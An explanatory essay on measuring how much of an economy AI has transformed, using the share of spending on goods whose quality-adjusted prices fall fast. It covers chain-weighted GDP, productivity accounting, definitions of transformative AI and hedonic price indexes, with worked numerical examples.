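# Using quality-adjusted prices to measure how much of the economy AI has transformed

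## Why prices might show what AI is changing

The cheapening share is the share of spending that goes to goods and services whose quality-adjusted prices fall faster than a stated cutoff. A quality-adjusted price accounts for changes in what a good can do. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, its quality-adjusted price has fallen. New technology usually reaches buyers as a lower price or as a better product for the same money, so the share is one way to gauge how far a technology such as artificial intelligence has changed an economy. "Cheapening share" is a working name, and no statistical agency appears to publish the figure, but it is built from ordinary parts of national accounting.

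### Nominal GDP, real GDP and the deflator

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It excludes what firms buy from one another and use up in production, such as the flour in a loaf of bread, because the price of the loaf already includes it. Nominal GDP values output at that year's prices. A good's spending share is the fraction of nominal GDP spent on it.

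Nominal GDP rises when people produce more or when prices go up. To separate the two, statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator. If spending on haircuts rises 5% and the haircut deflator rises 3%, the quantity of haircuts has grown by about 2%. Real GDP is total GDP with price changes removed, which is difficult to calculate because prices do not move together. Moulton (2003) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, explained that there is no single inflation number to remove.

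Suppose people in an economy buy only pages of translation and one other good. The other good always costs $1, and people buy 80 units of it every year. The price of translation halves each year, and people respond by buying twice as many pages.

| Year | Price per page | Pages | Spending on translation | Other spending | Nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 10 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
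| 2 | $1.00 | 20 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| 3 | $0.50 | 40 | $20 | $80 | $100 |

Nominal GDP does not move, and translation keeps its 20% share of spending. People nevertheless have more than before. How much more depends on whose prices the statistician uses. At year 1 prices, year 2 output is worth $120 against $100, a gain of 20%. At year 2 prices, it is worth $100 against $90, a gain of 11%. The Fisher index, the formula behind US real GDP, takes the geometric mean of the two ratios:

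Q = √[(Σp₁q₂ / Σp₁q₁) × (Σp₂q₂ / Σp₂q₁)]

where p and q are the prices and quantities of each good in years 1 and 2. Here that gives √(1.20 × 1.11) ≈ 1.155, so real GDP grows by 15.5%. The economy's overall deflator falls by 13.4%, which exactly offsets the growth and leaves nominal GDP flat.

The BEA also describes a similar index, the Törnqvist, which shows the role of spending shares more clearly. It multiplies the logarithmic growth in each good's quantity by the good's average share of spending over the two years and sums the results. Translation's share is 0.2 and its quantity doubles, so the sum is 0.2 × ln 2, or growth of 14.9%. A good's contribution to real growth is closely approximated by its own growth times its share of spending, so even a very large price fall has little effect on the total if the good accounts for only 0.1% of spending.

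For growth between year 2 and year 3, the statistician repeats the Fisher calculation with those two years' prices, then multiplies the annual results together. This method is called chain-weighting. In the example, growth is again 15.5%, and total growth over the whole period is 33%. Before 1996 the BEA used the prices of a single base year. With year 1 as the base, that method would show 60% growth, because it would count every extra page at $2 even after the price had dropped to 50 cents.

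The distortion was large in practice. Computer prices were falling very quickly in the late 1990s, and the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* puts US growth in 1998 at just under 4% with chain weights and 6.6% with fixed weights.

Chain-weighted quantities can give misleading shares of the economy. Statisticians often express real quantities in "chained dollars", meaning the dollars of a reference year. In chained year 1 dollars, year 3 translation comes to $80 and the other good to $80, but real GDP comes to only $133, less than their sum. Dividing $80 by $133 would suggest that translation makes up 60% of the economy, when buyers spend 20% of their money on it. For this reason, according to the BEA's glossary entry *Chained-dollar estimates*, chained dollars should not be used to calculate component shares. The cheapening share therefore has to use nominal spending.

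### From falling prices to rising productivity

Productivity is output per unit of input. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) distinguishes labour productivity, usually GDP per hour worked, from total factor productivity (TFP), which counts both labour and capital as inputs. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contribution of inputs from output growth. Suppose output grows 3%, hours worked 1% and capital 2%, and that labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%. The inputs then contribute 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4 percentage points of growth. The remaining 1.6 points are TFP growth, which includes the effects of better technology, better organisation and any errors in the data.

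Prices offer a second way to measure the same quantity, without counting output or watching anyone work. In the translator example, if translators' time is the only cost, they earn $20 an hour, and competition keeps the price of a page equal to what it costs to produce, then a price of $2 means that a translator produces 10 pages an hour. If a year later the price is $1 and the wage is $21, a translator must be producing 21 pages an hour.

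With several inputs the rule becomes:

growth in price = growth in input costs − growth in TFP

where input costs are an average of wages, the cost of capital and other input prices, weighted by each input's share of total cost. It follows from the accounting identity that revenue equals total cost when there is no excess profit. The comparison with wages is essential. A haircut whose price rises 4% in a year when wages rise 4% probably takes as long as it did before. A service whose price rises 1% in the same year has become more productive even though its price went up.

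Price data could therefore help detect a new technology. To find out whether AI has changed bookkeeping, an economist could survey firms about their software, but firms may not know how much of their work depends on AI, and using a tool does not mean that it helps. The price of a set of accounts, measured against bookkeepers' wages, reflects whatever AI has contributed, including AI built into a supplier's product. Prices are also used to calculate productivity. An industry's measured total factor productivity depends on its real output, which depends on its price deflator, so an error in the deflator causes an error in measured productivity.

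Inferring productivity from prices requires assumptions about competition, pricing and input costs. A firm with little competition can keep its price up while its costs collapse, so the price won't reflect the improvement. A firm that sells below cost to win customers can look more productive than it is. Cheaper energy or imports can lower a price with no change in technology. Even when a price falls because productivity rose, AI may not be the cause. Televisions became cheaper for decades without much help from AI. A high cheapening share is best read as evidence that something is transforming production, and more evidence is needed to attribute the change to AI.

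In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue that AI's effects outside data-centre investment are still nearly invisible in GDP, and that waiting will only partly solve the problem. AI activity is scattered across industry categories such as cloud computing, software and professional services. Most AI output is also an intermediate good, which firms buy and use up in production, so it isn't counted in final GDP. And official price indexes rarely deal with anything that improves as quickly as AI. Korinek and McKelvey's deflator for the output of AI models falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly sixteen times as much as it did a year earlier. Among official deflators, a fall of 20–30% a year is already an outlier. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that their figure rests on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value is uncertain. Coyle and Poquiz, economists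 at Cambridge, also expect AI to be hard to measure within current statistical frameworks, and call for more detailed data on tasks and outcomes.

In the translation example, if the statistical agency had missed the fall in price and kept recording $2 a page, it would have counted $20 of spending as ten pages, the same as before, and recorded no growth in real GDP. When spending on a good stays flat, the technology's effect can show up only in the deflator.

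### What counts as transformative AI

People who want to know how much AI has changed the economy often ask instead when "transformative AI" will arrive. The term spread largely through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition deliberately doesn't specify what the AI is like, so a system that lacked many human abilities would still qualify if its effects were large enough.

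Karnofsky admitted that this leaves "a great deal of room for judgment" and offered a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might. He described even this version as far from precise.

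Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change than the one intended. It judged that the change in human well-being and power after the first industrial revolution was far greater than the effects of the Black Death and of both world wars.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, also a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI numerically, as AI capable of causing a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The figure comes from the industrial revolution, before which the world economy grew roughly 0.1% a year and after which it grew roughly 1%. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring it to 20–30%. The world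 economy would then double in less than four years, compared with 23 to 35 years at the present rate.

Other definitions of transformative AI differ. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal require TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average. In a country where TFP has grown 1% a year, 3% would be enough. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, whatever its effect on growth.

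Such differences move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain much of the disagreement over timelines, though people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

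### Why a share is easier to check

A forecast is useful only if people can agree afterwards whether it came true, and both main definitions make that difficult. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) reviewed four definitions in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, including those that refer to the industrial revolution, since nobody had specified what a comparable change would look like. They proposed separate levels of transformation for permanently changing one domain (as nuclear weapons changed war), spreading through the whole economy (as electricity did), and altering the course of civilisation.

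Growth in world output doesn't easily settle how AI compares with the industrial revolution. Output grew less than threefold between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the industrial revolution, and by some estimates about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Measured by growth over a lifetime, the computer age has arguably already surpassed the industrial revolution, so it is hard to say what AI would have to add.

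The tenfold definition looks firmer because world growth is a published number, but that number alone can't show whether the definition has been met. Cotra's version concerns what AI could do if its owners sold it freely wherever it was profitable. If they kept it for military advantage instead, the definition could be met without any acceleration in the statistics. If growth did accelerate, somebody would still have to show that AI caused it. The definition also excludes a world that AI remakes over a century of ordinary growth, though many people would consider that world transformed.

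Counting automated tasks runs into a different problem, because the list of tasks keeps changing. In an earlier draft of their research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people have since moved on to other tasks. They doubt that any single indicator has a sharp threshold above which AI counts as transformative, and recommend following a range of indicators.

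A rough idea of transformative AI, such as "as big as the industrial revolution", is enough for a foundation deciding whether to take AI seriously, but it is a poor basis for saying how far along an economy was last year. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues for defining transformative AI by its observed economic impact, because productivity growth captures useful work almost by definition. The cheapening share applies the same principle to individual goods. Once someone has fixed the cutoff, the list of goods and the price indexes, anyone with the same data will calculate the same percentage. If the share rises from 2% to 5%, readers can inspect the goods behind the increase without having to decide whether the revolution has begun.

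Even if people agree on the number, there are two serious reasons to doubt that it is a good measure. The first is that the prices may be wrong. To hold quality constant, statisticians must judge how much better this year's product is than last year's, sometimes by regressing price on measured characteristics. This is manageable for a laptop but much harder for a diagnosis or a school lesson. If they miss the improvement in a service, it stays out of the cheapening share, however much AI has improved it.

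The other doubt, which would remain even if every price were accurate, is that spending can shift away from the things AI makes cheaper. Buyers in the translation example ordered twice as many pages when the price halved, which kept translation at 20% of spending. If they had wanted only 14 pages, they would have spent $14 on translation and had $6 more for everything else, and translation's share would have dropped to 14% in the same year its price halved. Economists call this drift of spending towards sectors where productivity grows slowly the Baumol effect. A low cheapening share could therefore mean that AI has made little difference, or that it has made some things so cheap that people spend hardly anything on them.

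## Defining the share of spending on fast-cheapening goods

Written as a formula, the cheapening share is:

S(c) = Σ sᵢ × 1[rᵢ < −c]

Here sᵢ is the share of spending on good i, rᵢ is the yearly change in its quality-adjusted price relative to a yardstick such as wages, and c is the cutoff. The bracket equals 1 if the price falls faster than the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this sum. The closest work is *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI as a kind of capital made up of software, data and computing power, and takes a falling rental price for that capital as an early sign that AI will spread. That indicator tracks the price of one input, while the cheapening share covers all spending, so nobody has to decide which products count as AI.

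Suppose an economy has five sectors, with these shares of spending and price changes over one year. The figures are invented.

| Sector | Share of spending | Price change relative to wages | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5% | −40% | −2.0 |
| Electronics | 15% | −12% | −1.8 |
| Household goods | 20% | −4% | −0.8 |
| Housing | 25% | +2% | +0.5 |
| Health and education | 35% | +4% | +1.4 |
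| Total | 100% | | −2.7 |

A change of −12% means that people need 12% less working time than last year to buy the same electronics. With a cutoff of 15%, only computing counts, and the cheapening share is 5%. A cutoff of 10% adds electronics and raises the share to 20%. A cutoff of 3% also adds household goods and raises it to 40%. The average price change, weighted by spending, is −2.7% whatever the cutoff.

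### The cutoff and the window

Few goods get 15% cheaper every year, so a high cutoff identifies goods whose production is changing in an unusual way. A low cutoff also includes slower improvement in larger sectors, which can matter as much. Electronics, for example, lowers the average by 1.8 points, nearly as much as computing does. But a low cutoff also includes goods that are improving at an ordinary rate. If wages usually outpace prices by 1–2% a year, the typical good already gets that much cheaper relative to wages, and a 3% cutoff is not far above that.

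With any cutoff, a small difference in one good's price change can move the share a lot. If electronics prices had fallen by 9.9% instead of 12%, the share at a 10% cutoff would have dropped from 20% to 5%, while the weighted average would have moved only from −2.7% to −2.4%. The share also ignores how far a price falls beyond the cutoff. If computing prices had fallen by 80% instead of 40%, the share would have stayed the same, while the average would have moved to −4.7%.

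The simplest remedy is to publish the share at several cutoffs. In the example, every cutoff from 12% to just under 40% gives a share of 5%. A share that changes sharply between nearby cutoffs deserves less trust, especially since price indexes for the same good can differ by more than the gap between cutoffs. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *Prices of High-Tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation*, report that their preferred index for desktop microprocessors fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the closest official index fell 6%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of running AI models falls about 70% a year when capability is held constant, while the average price that buyers pay falls 17%. AI therefore counts as fast-cheapening at a 15% cutoff on either measure, but at a 20% cutoff only when capability is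 held constant.

The window is the period over which the price change is measured. A one-year window gives the earliest signal, but an oil glut can push petrol past the cutoff with no change in technology. A five-year window smooths out such episodes but can also hide real technological change. Suppose a good's price falls 40% in one year and then holds steady for four. With a one-year window and a 15% cutoff, the good counts only in the first year. With a five-year window, its price falls by an average of 9.7% a year, so it never counts.

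Long windows also combine very different periods. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, show that productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing grew 8.3% a year from 1987 to 1997 and 1.2% a year from 2009 to 2023. A five-year window excludes much of AI, because a product that went on sale three years ago has no starting price. A three-year window is a reasonable compromise, with the one-year figure reported beside it as an early warning.

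### Wages or the general price level

Price changes need to be measured relative to other prices, because otherwise the share would depend on inflation. The price of a good that gets 8% cheaper relative to everything else would fall by about 8% in a year of stable prices but hardly at all in a year of 8% inflation.

Measuring each price against the general price level removes inflation, but it also sets the average price change to zero. Dividing each price in the example by the overall average changes computing's −40% to −38.3%, electronics' −12% to −9.6% and household goods' −4% to −1.3%. The share falls from 20% to 5% at a 10% cutoff, and from 40% to 20% at a 3% cutoff. If AI made every good 10% cheaper relative to wages, no good would get cheaper relative to the general price level, and the share would be zero.

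This yardstick shows which sectors have faster productivity growth. Bontadini and colleagues use economist Nicholas Oulton's result that, in the long run, the rate at which AI capital gets cheaper relative to other output roughly equals the gap in TFP growth between the sector that makes it and the sectors that use it. The relative quality-adjusted price can fall sharply even when the posted price stays the same. If an AI subscription stays at $20 a month while the service improves by 30% and general prices rise 3%, its relative quality-adjusted price falls by about 25%.

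Wages are the better yardstick for judging how much of an economy has changed, because prices in every sector can fall relative to wages at once. But AI may also affect wages. If a good's price falls 15% while AI pushes wages down 10%, its price relative to wages falls by less than 6%, and the good misses a 10% cutoff because wages fell. When wages are falling, an analyst should look at both versions of the measure.

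### Whose spending, and how finely to divide it

Shares of consumer spending show what is happening to the cost of living, while shares of industry value added (each industry's sales minus its purchases from other industries) show where production is changing. Value added also covers goods for investment, government and export, but it has no price of its own because nobody buys it. Statisticians derive one from the prices of an industry's output and inputs, so errors in either affect the result.

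The two kinds of data can also show different price changes for the same goods. Atalay and colleagues compared US consumer price indexes, which cover 212 categories of consumption, with the output price indexes of 414 industries and with import prices. For durable goods, the industry and import indexes rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the consumer indexes. Part of the difference arises because consumer prices include shops' margins as well as imports, but they conclude that the producer indexes allow too little for better quality. A durable good whose price falls 11% a year in the consumer data could show a fall of 8.4% in the industry data and miss a 10% cutoff.

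Combining goods can move the share in either direction. If the statistical agency in the example reported computing and electronics as one sector, its price would fall 19%, and the share at a 15% cutoff would rise from 5% to 20%. If the agency instead combined computing with household goods, the combined price would fall 11.2%, so the share would be zero at a 15% cutoff and 40% at a 10% cutoff. The weighted average would stay at −2.7% in every case. Official categories do hide differences this large. From 1987 to 2009, TFP in making computers and peripherals grew 15% a year, about twice the rate of the wider industry to which official statistics assign it.

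Goods can also be divided too finely. Most AI companies keep the price of an existing model fixed and release a better one, which buyers switch to. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the prices of versions already on sale do not fall. If each version counted as a separate good, AI would never pass any cutoff for price decline. The best level of detail is the finest one at which old and new versions of a product still share a price index.

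### Current or fixed weights

Current weights count each good by what people spend on it now. The shares add up to 100%, new products enter as soon as people buy them, and the result matches the weights in real GDP. But spending often moves away from goods that get cheap, so the share can fall while a technology spreads. Korinek and McKelvey, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), point to semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed modest through decades of enormous growth in quality-adjusted output.

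Fixed weights use spending from a base year, so a good's weight stays the same however cheap it gets. They work for measuring how much of the 2019 economy has since become cheap, but not for studying AI services, on which people spent almost nothing in 2019.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, opposes base-year weights, though he thinks current weights also have serious flaws. He argues that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, base-year weights would show explosive economic growth, even though the only change was that people on the beach could drink free juice. Under current weights, orange juice would soon account for almost no spending. Current weights are the better default for the cheapening share, with a base-year version reported alongside to catch goods that dropped out of the total only because they became so cheap.

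### Productivity growth as an alternative to a cutoff

Analysts can avoid using a cutoff by estimating productivity growth directly from the same price data, since price growth equals input cost growth minus TFP growth. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, apply this rule to each US industry. They separate inputs into five kinds of capital, workers with and without a bachelor's degree, and purchases of energy, materials and services.

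Suppose an accountancy industry spends 60% of its revenue on staff, 15% on capital and 25% on AI software. Wages rise 4%, the cost of capital rises 2%, and the software gets 10% cheaper. Input costs then rise by 2.4 + 0.3 − 2.5 = 0.2%. If the price of a set of accounts also rises 0.2%, the industry's TFP has not grown. If the price falls 1.8%, TFP has grown 2%. In the first case, accounts still get 3.8% cheaper relative to wages, mainly because the software got cheaper. The cheapening share counts the suppliers' progress as accountancy's, whereas under TFP it counts toward the industry that made it.

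TFP is sensitive to errors in input prices. If an official index misses part of a fall in chip prices, chip makers look less productive than they are, and computer makers look more productive because their inputs appear to cost more than they do. Byrne and colleagues replaced official prices for high-tech products with research indexes that fall faster. They found faster TFP growth in the high-tech sectors, slower growth everywhere else, and little change in the total.

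Adding up industries' TFP growth requires a different set of weights. A simple average weighted by value added would be too low, because an improvement in software also helps the industries that use it. The right weight, which the economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1961, is an industry's total sales divided by GDP. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that these Domar weights give the correct total for a competitive economy with constant returns to scale:

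growth in aggregate TFP = Σ (salesᵢ / GDP) × growth in TFPᵢ

The accountancy industry might belong to an economy like this:

| Industry | Total sales | Bought from other industries | Value added | Sold to consumers | Domar weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 | 0.10 |
| Accountancy | $40 | $10 | $30 | $40 | 0.40 |
| Everything else | $60 | $0 | $60 | $60 | 0.60 |
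| Total | $110 | $10 | $100 | $100 | 1.10 |

The Domar weights add up to more than 1 because the $10 of software that accountants buy is counted in both the software industry's sales and their own. This double counting is deliberate, because if every industry becomes 1% more productive, accountants gain from both their own improvement and cheaper software, and aggregate TFP rises 1.1%. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) shows that the total of the weights equals the average of the industries' output multipliers, weighted by GDP. An output multiplier is the total sales along the supply chain generated by a dollar of final spending on an industry's product. Here it is $1.25 for accountancy and $1 for everything else, which averages to $1.10.

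The result is a single growth rate, which measures the size of the improvement but not its breadth. One industry improving enormously and many improving a little can produce the same rate. The cheapening share measures breadth instead, so the two measures work best together.

### When Hulten's theorem fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Walmart and US electricity production each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal loss of productivity in either would do equal damage. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that losing electricity would obviously be worse, because shoppers can go to another store but factories can't run on anything else. When something essential becomes scarce, people spend more on it, so its Domar weight rises during the shock.

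They tested this on the oil crises of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimate that supply fell by 13%. Using the 1972 share, the loss of world output is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, it is 0.61%, almost three times as much. The Törnqvist index makes the same correction by averaging spending shares.

A large productivity improvement raises aggregate output by less than Hulten's theorem predicts when other goods can't easily be replaced by the one that improved. Suppose TFP doubles in a sector with a Domar weight of 5%. The theorem predicts a gain of 5% × ln 2, or about 3.5%. If the sector's weight shrinks to 3% as its output becomes cheap, the average weight is 4% and the gain is about 2.8%. If buyers instead switch to the cheaper product and the weight doubles to 10%, the gain is about 5.2%. Predicting the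 effect of a large improvement therefore requires forecasting spending as well as productivity.

Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US TFP would have grown 87% between 1948 and 2014 if industries had kept their 1948 weights. It grew only 68%, because spending shifted towards industries that improved slowly. Updating the weights every year removes most of the error that fixed weights cause in past data, since few industries change much in a year. AI services are an exception, because their quality-adjusted prices fall by more than half in a year.

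The theorem also assumes that prices equal the cost of producing one more unit. In an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee explains that when firms charge more than that, sales no longer measure how much an input contributes to output. Moving workers and capital between firms then changes aggregate productivity even if no firm has improved. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that such shifts, mainly towards firms with high markups, account for about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2014. This matters for AI because a few companies do most of the investment in leading models.

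### AI that firms buy

Consumers in the accountancy example never buy AI software, so it has no weight in a cheapening share based on consumer spending. Suppose software makers become 10% more productive, wages stay the same and the software gets about 10% cheaper. Software is a quarter of accountants' costs, so accounts get 2.5% cheaper. Accounts are 40% of consumer spending, so consumer prices fall by 1% on average. Multiplying the 10% productivity gain by software's Domar weight of 0.10 gives the same figure. With a 5% cutoff, the cheapening share is 10% by value added, because software passes the cutoff, and zero by consumer spending, because accounts don't. The software would have to get 40% cheaper in a year for accounts to reach a 10% cutoff through its price alone.

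Real AI spending has the same problem, and accounting rules make it worse. A firm's purchase of its own servers and software counts in GDP as investment, but renting the same capability through the cloud is usually recorded as an intermediate purchase, which GDP excludes. Bontadini and colleagues argue that part of this rental spending is payment for capital. Moving a workload to the cloud can therefore take the spending on it out of final spending without changing what the AI does.

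Consumers gain only if firms pass on their savings. If the accountants don't lower their prices, they make an extra $1 of profit, consumer prices don't move, and every version of the measure that uses consumer spending is zero. Highfill and Samuels expect competition to make firms pass savings down the production chain. Their first regressions on US industry data are consistent with this but don't show that AI was the cause.

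Savings may also take time to appear. Brookings' *Counting AI* notes that firms mostly record AI spending as a current expense, so their costs rise before they have retrained staff and reorganised work to use it. In those years, the industries that adopt AI earliest can look less productive than the rest. An analyst could follow AI's effects more directly by tracking each industry's AI spending and deflating it with a quality-adjusted price index. Highfill and Samuels call it crucial that statisticians develop both the spending data and the index.

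## Building a price index that holds quality constant

When products stay the same, a statistician can build a price index simply by dividing each product's price this year by its price last year and averaging the ratios, weighted by spending. But when a firm replaces a product with a better one, the two prices are for different products. The goods that improve fastest are often the ones that firms replace most frequently, so the cheapening share depends heavily on how the statistician handles replacements.

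A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. In year 1, a shop sells a model of quality 1 for $10 and a model of quality 2 for $20, and buyers spend the same total on each. In year 2, the quality-1 model is gone, the quality-2 model still costs $20, and a new quality-3 model also costs $20.

### Matched models, overlaps and costs

A matched-model index compares only the models on sale in both years. In the example, that is the quality-2 model, whose price didn't change, so the index shows no change. The method assumes that the quality-adjusted prices of models that entered or left the market changed at the same rate as the price of the model that stayed. This is roughly true when sellers mark down old models as better ones arrive. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found in *Quality Adjustment at Scale* that a memory card loses about half its price over its life, so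 the prices of older cards reflect much of the benefit of newer ones. In the example, the index misses the improvement because the shop never marks down the old model.

Agencies can't price every product, so they follow a sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the US consumer price index (CPI), follows each item for up to four years. When an item disappears, an analyst picks a replacement and decides whether it is comparable to the old item. If it is, the whole price difference counts as a price change. If it isn't, the analyst usually attributes the whole difference to quality and leaves it out of the index. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) reported that roughly 10% of CPI items needed a quality adjustment each year.

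Overlap pricing lets the statistician switch models without judging their quality, provided that both are on sale at the same time. Suppose that in year 3 the shop drops the quality-2 model and cuts the quality-3 model to $18. The statistician measures the change from year 1 to year 2 on the old model, measures the change from year 2 to year 3 on the new one, and multiplies:

(20 / 20) × (18 / 20) = 0.90

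The index falls 10% over the two years. The method assumes that the price gap between the models in year 2 equals the value of the quality gap. Both cost $20 that year, so the method treats them as equally good, and the index leaves out the extra unit of quality.

When a producer knows what an improvement cost, statisticians can subtract that amount from the price increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives the example of a firm that starts galvanising its nails and raises the price from $1.25 to $2.00. If galvanising adds 50 cents to the cost of a nail, the quality-adjusted price rises 20% instead of 60%. This approach works badly for computers, because their makers often deliver a much better machine at no extra cost.

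### Regressing price on characteristics

A hedonic regression uses the prices of many models of a product to estimate how much each characteristic adds to the price. For one such regression on desktop computers, the BLS collected 2,022 prices from manufacturers' websites and estimated that a gigabyte of memory added $25.77. If a $1,000 computer gains 1.5 gigabytes and still costs $1,000, the improvement is worth $38.66, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen 3.9%. The BLS uses such estimates to adjust individual items in a matched-model index, while researchers more often build the whole index from the regression.

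The time-dummy method pools prices from two or more periods in a single regression:

ln pᵢₜ = α + Σ βₖxₖᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here pᵢₜ is the price of model i in period t, xₖᵢ is the amount of characteristic k that it has, and βₖ is the effect of that characteristic on the log price. The term δₜ is the period effect, which is zero in the first period, and εᵢₜ is whatever the regression can't explain. The quality-adjusted price change is e^δ − 1. (Averaging logs introduces a small bias, and the BLS added a correction for it to its microprocessor index in January 2024.)

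The method assumes that a characteristic is worth the same in every period it pools, which isn't true in the example. In year 1, each extra unit of quality doubles the price, while in year 2 the third unit adds nothing to the price. The regression estimates a single value between the two, 41% per unit. Average quality rises by one unit between the years, and the geometric mean price also rises 41%, from $14.14 to $20. The regression therefore attributes the whole increase to quality, and the measured quality-adjusted price change is zero.

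The old model's stale price causes this result, because an unweighted regression gives the old and new models equal weight. If the new model has 90% of year 2 sales, a sales-weighted regression shows a fall of 31%. Using only each model's launch price gives a fall of 50%.

Hedonic imputation lets the value of quality change over time by estimating a separate price schedule for each year and using it to fill in missing prices. On the year 1 schedule, where price doubles with each unit of quality, a quality-3 model would have cost $40. In year 2 it costs half that, $20, while the price of the quality-2 model hasn't changed. The geometric mean of the two price ratios is √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71, a fall of 29%. If the quality-3 model has 90% of sales, the sales-weighted mean is 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.54, a fall of 46%.

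Imputation can also go in the other direction, estimating what the year 1 models would cost in year 2. The year 2 price is $20 at every quality level, so the quality-1 model doubles in price and the index rises 41%. The hedonic Törnqvist index averages the logs of the two results.

| Method | Price change, year 1 to year 2 |
|---|---|
| Matched model | 0% |
| Time dummy, equal weights | 0% |
| Time dummy, sales weights | −31% |
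| Time dummy, launch prices only | −50% |
| Imputation over year 2 models, equal weights | −29% |
| Imputation over year 2 models, sales weights | −46% |
| Imputation over year 1 models | +41% |
| Hedonic Törnqvist, sales weights | −13% |

Real indexes vary less because they draw on more models and their price schedules change less abruptly. But one weakness in the example remains in larger samples. No quality-3 model existed in year 1, so the $40 is an extrapolation. If price were proportional to quality, which fits the two year 1 prices equally well, the figure would be $30, and the fall over the year 2 models would be 18% instead of 29%. New products often lie beyond the range of the old ones, where the data are least informative.

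### Rolling windows and splicing

Building a monthly index by multiplying month-to-month changes can cause chain drift, where the index fails to return to its starting level even after every price has. For example, shoppers stock up during a sale, so the price cut gets a large weight and the later increase gets a small one. Pooling all the months in one regression avoids this drift, but it holds the value of each characteristic fixed for years, and each new month of data changes figures that the agency has already published.

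As a compromise, the statistician can run a time-dummy regression on a rolling window of, say, 13 months, then drop the oldest month, add the newest and run it again. Splicing joins each new result to the published series. Suppose the published index was 100 in February 2025 and 70 in January 2026, and the new window shows that prices fell 2% from January to February 2026 and 33% from February 2025 to February 2026. Joining at January 2026 gives a February 2026 index of 70 × 0.98 = 68.6, while joining at February 2025 gives 100 × 0.67 = 67. A mean splice averages the results from joining at every month the two windows share. The method assumes that the value of each characteristic is constant within a window, and the choice of splice can change the trend when successive windows show different price changes for the same months. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a rolling window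 for AI services.

Statisticians can test a chained index for drift by comparing it with one that averages the price changes between two months as calculated through every other month in the window. Brown and Smucker (2024) did this for televisions at the BLS in *Alternative data sources for high-tech products in the CPI*. Over two years, the chained hedonic index fell 16.88% and the drift-free version fell 16.94%. They attribute the close match to their stable weights and their use of predicted prices, which vary less than shop prices.

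### From cars to computers

Andrew Court, an economist for the US car industry, introduced the term "hedonic" for such indexes in 1939, when he regressed car prices on weight, wheelbase and horsepower. The method attracted little attention until 1961, when Zvi Griliches also applied it to cars in work for a committee reviewing the government's price statistics.

Computers made the case for quality adjustment much stronger. Gregory Chow estimated in 1967 that quality-adjusted mainframe prices had fallen 21% a year from 1960 to 1965. Robert Gordon later found a decline of 22% a year from 1951 to 1984, and Jack Triplett found one of 27% a year from 1953 to 1972. For personal computers, Ernst Berndt, Griliches and Neal Rappaport found a decline of 28% a year.

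The Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted hedonic computer prices in December 1985. It had developed the indexes with IBM, according to Strassner and Wasshausen, and later extended quality adjustment to semiconductors in the 1990s and photocopiers in the early 2000s. The BLS began a pilot study in 1987, and Sinclair and Catron (1990) described the resulting experimental indexes in *An experimental price index for the computer industry*.

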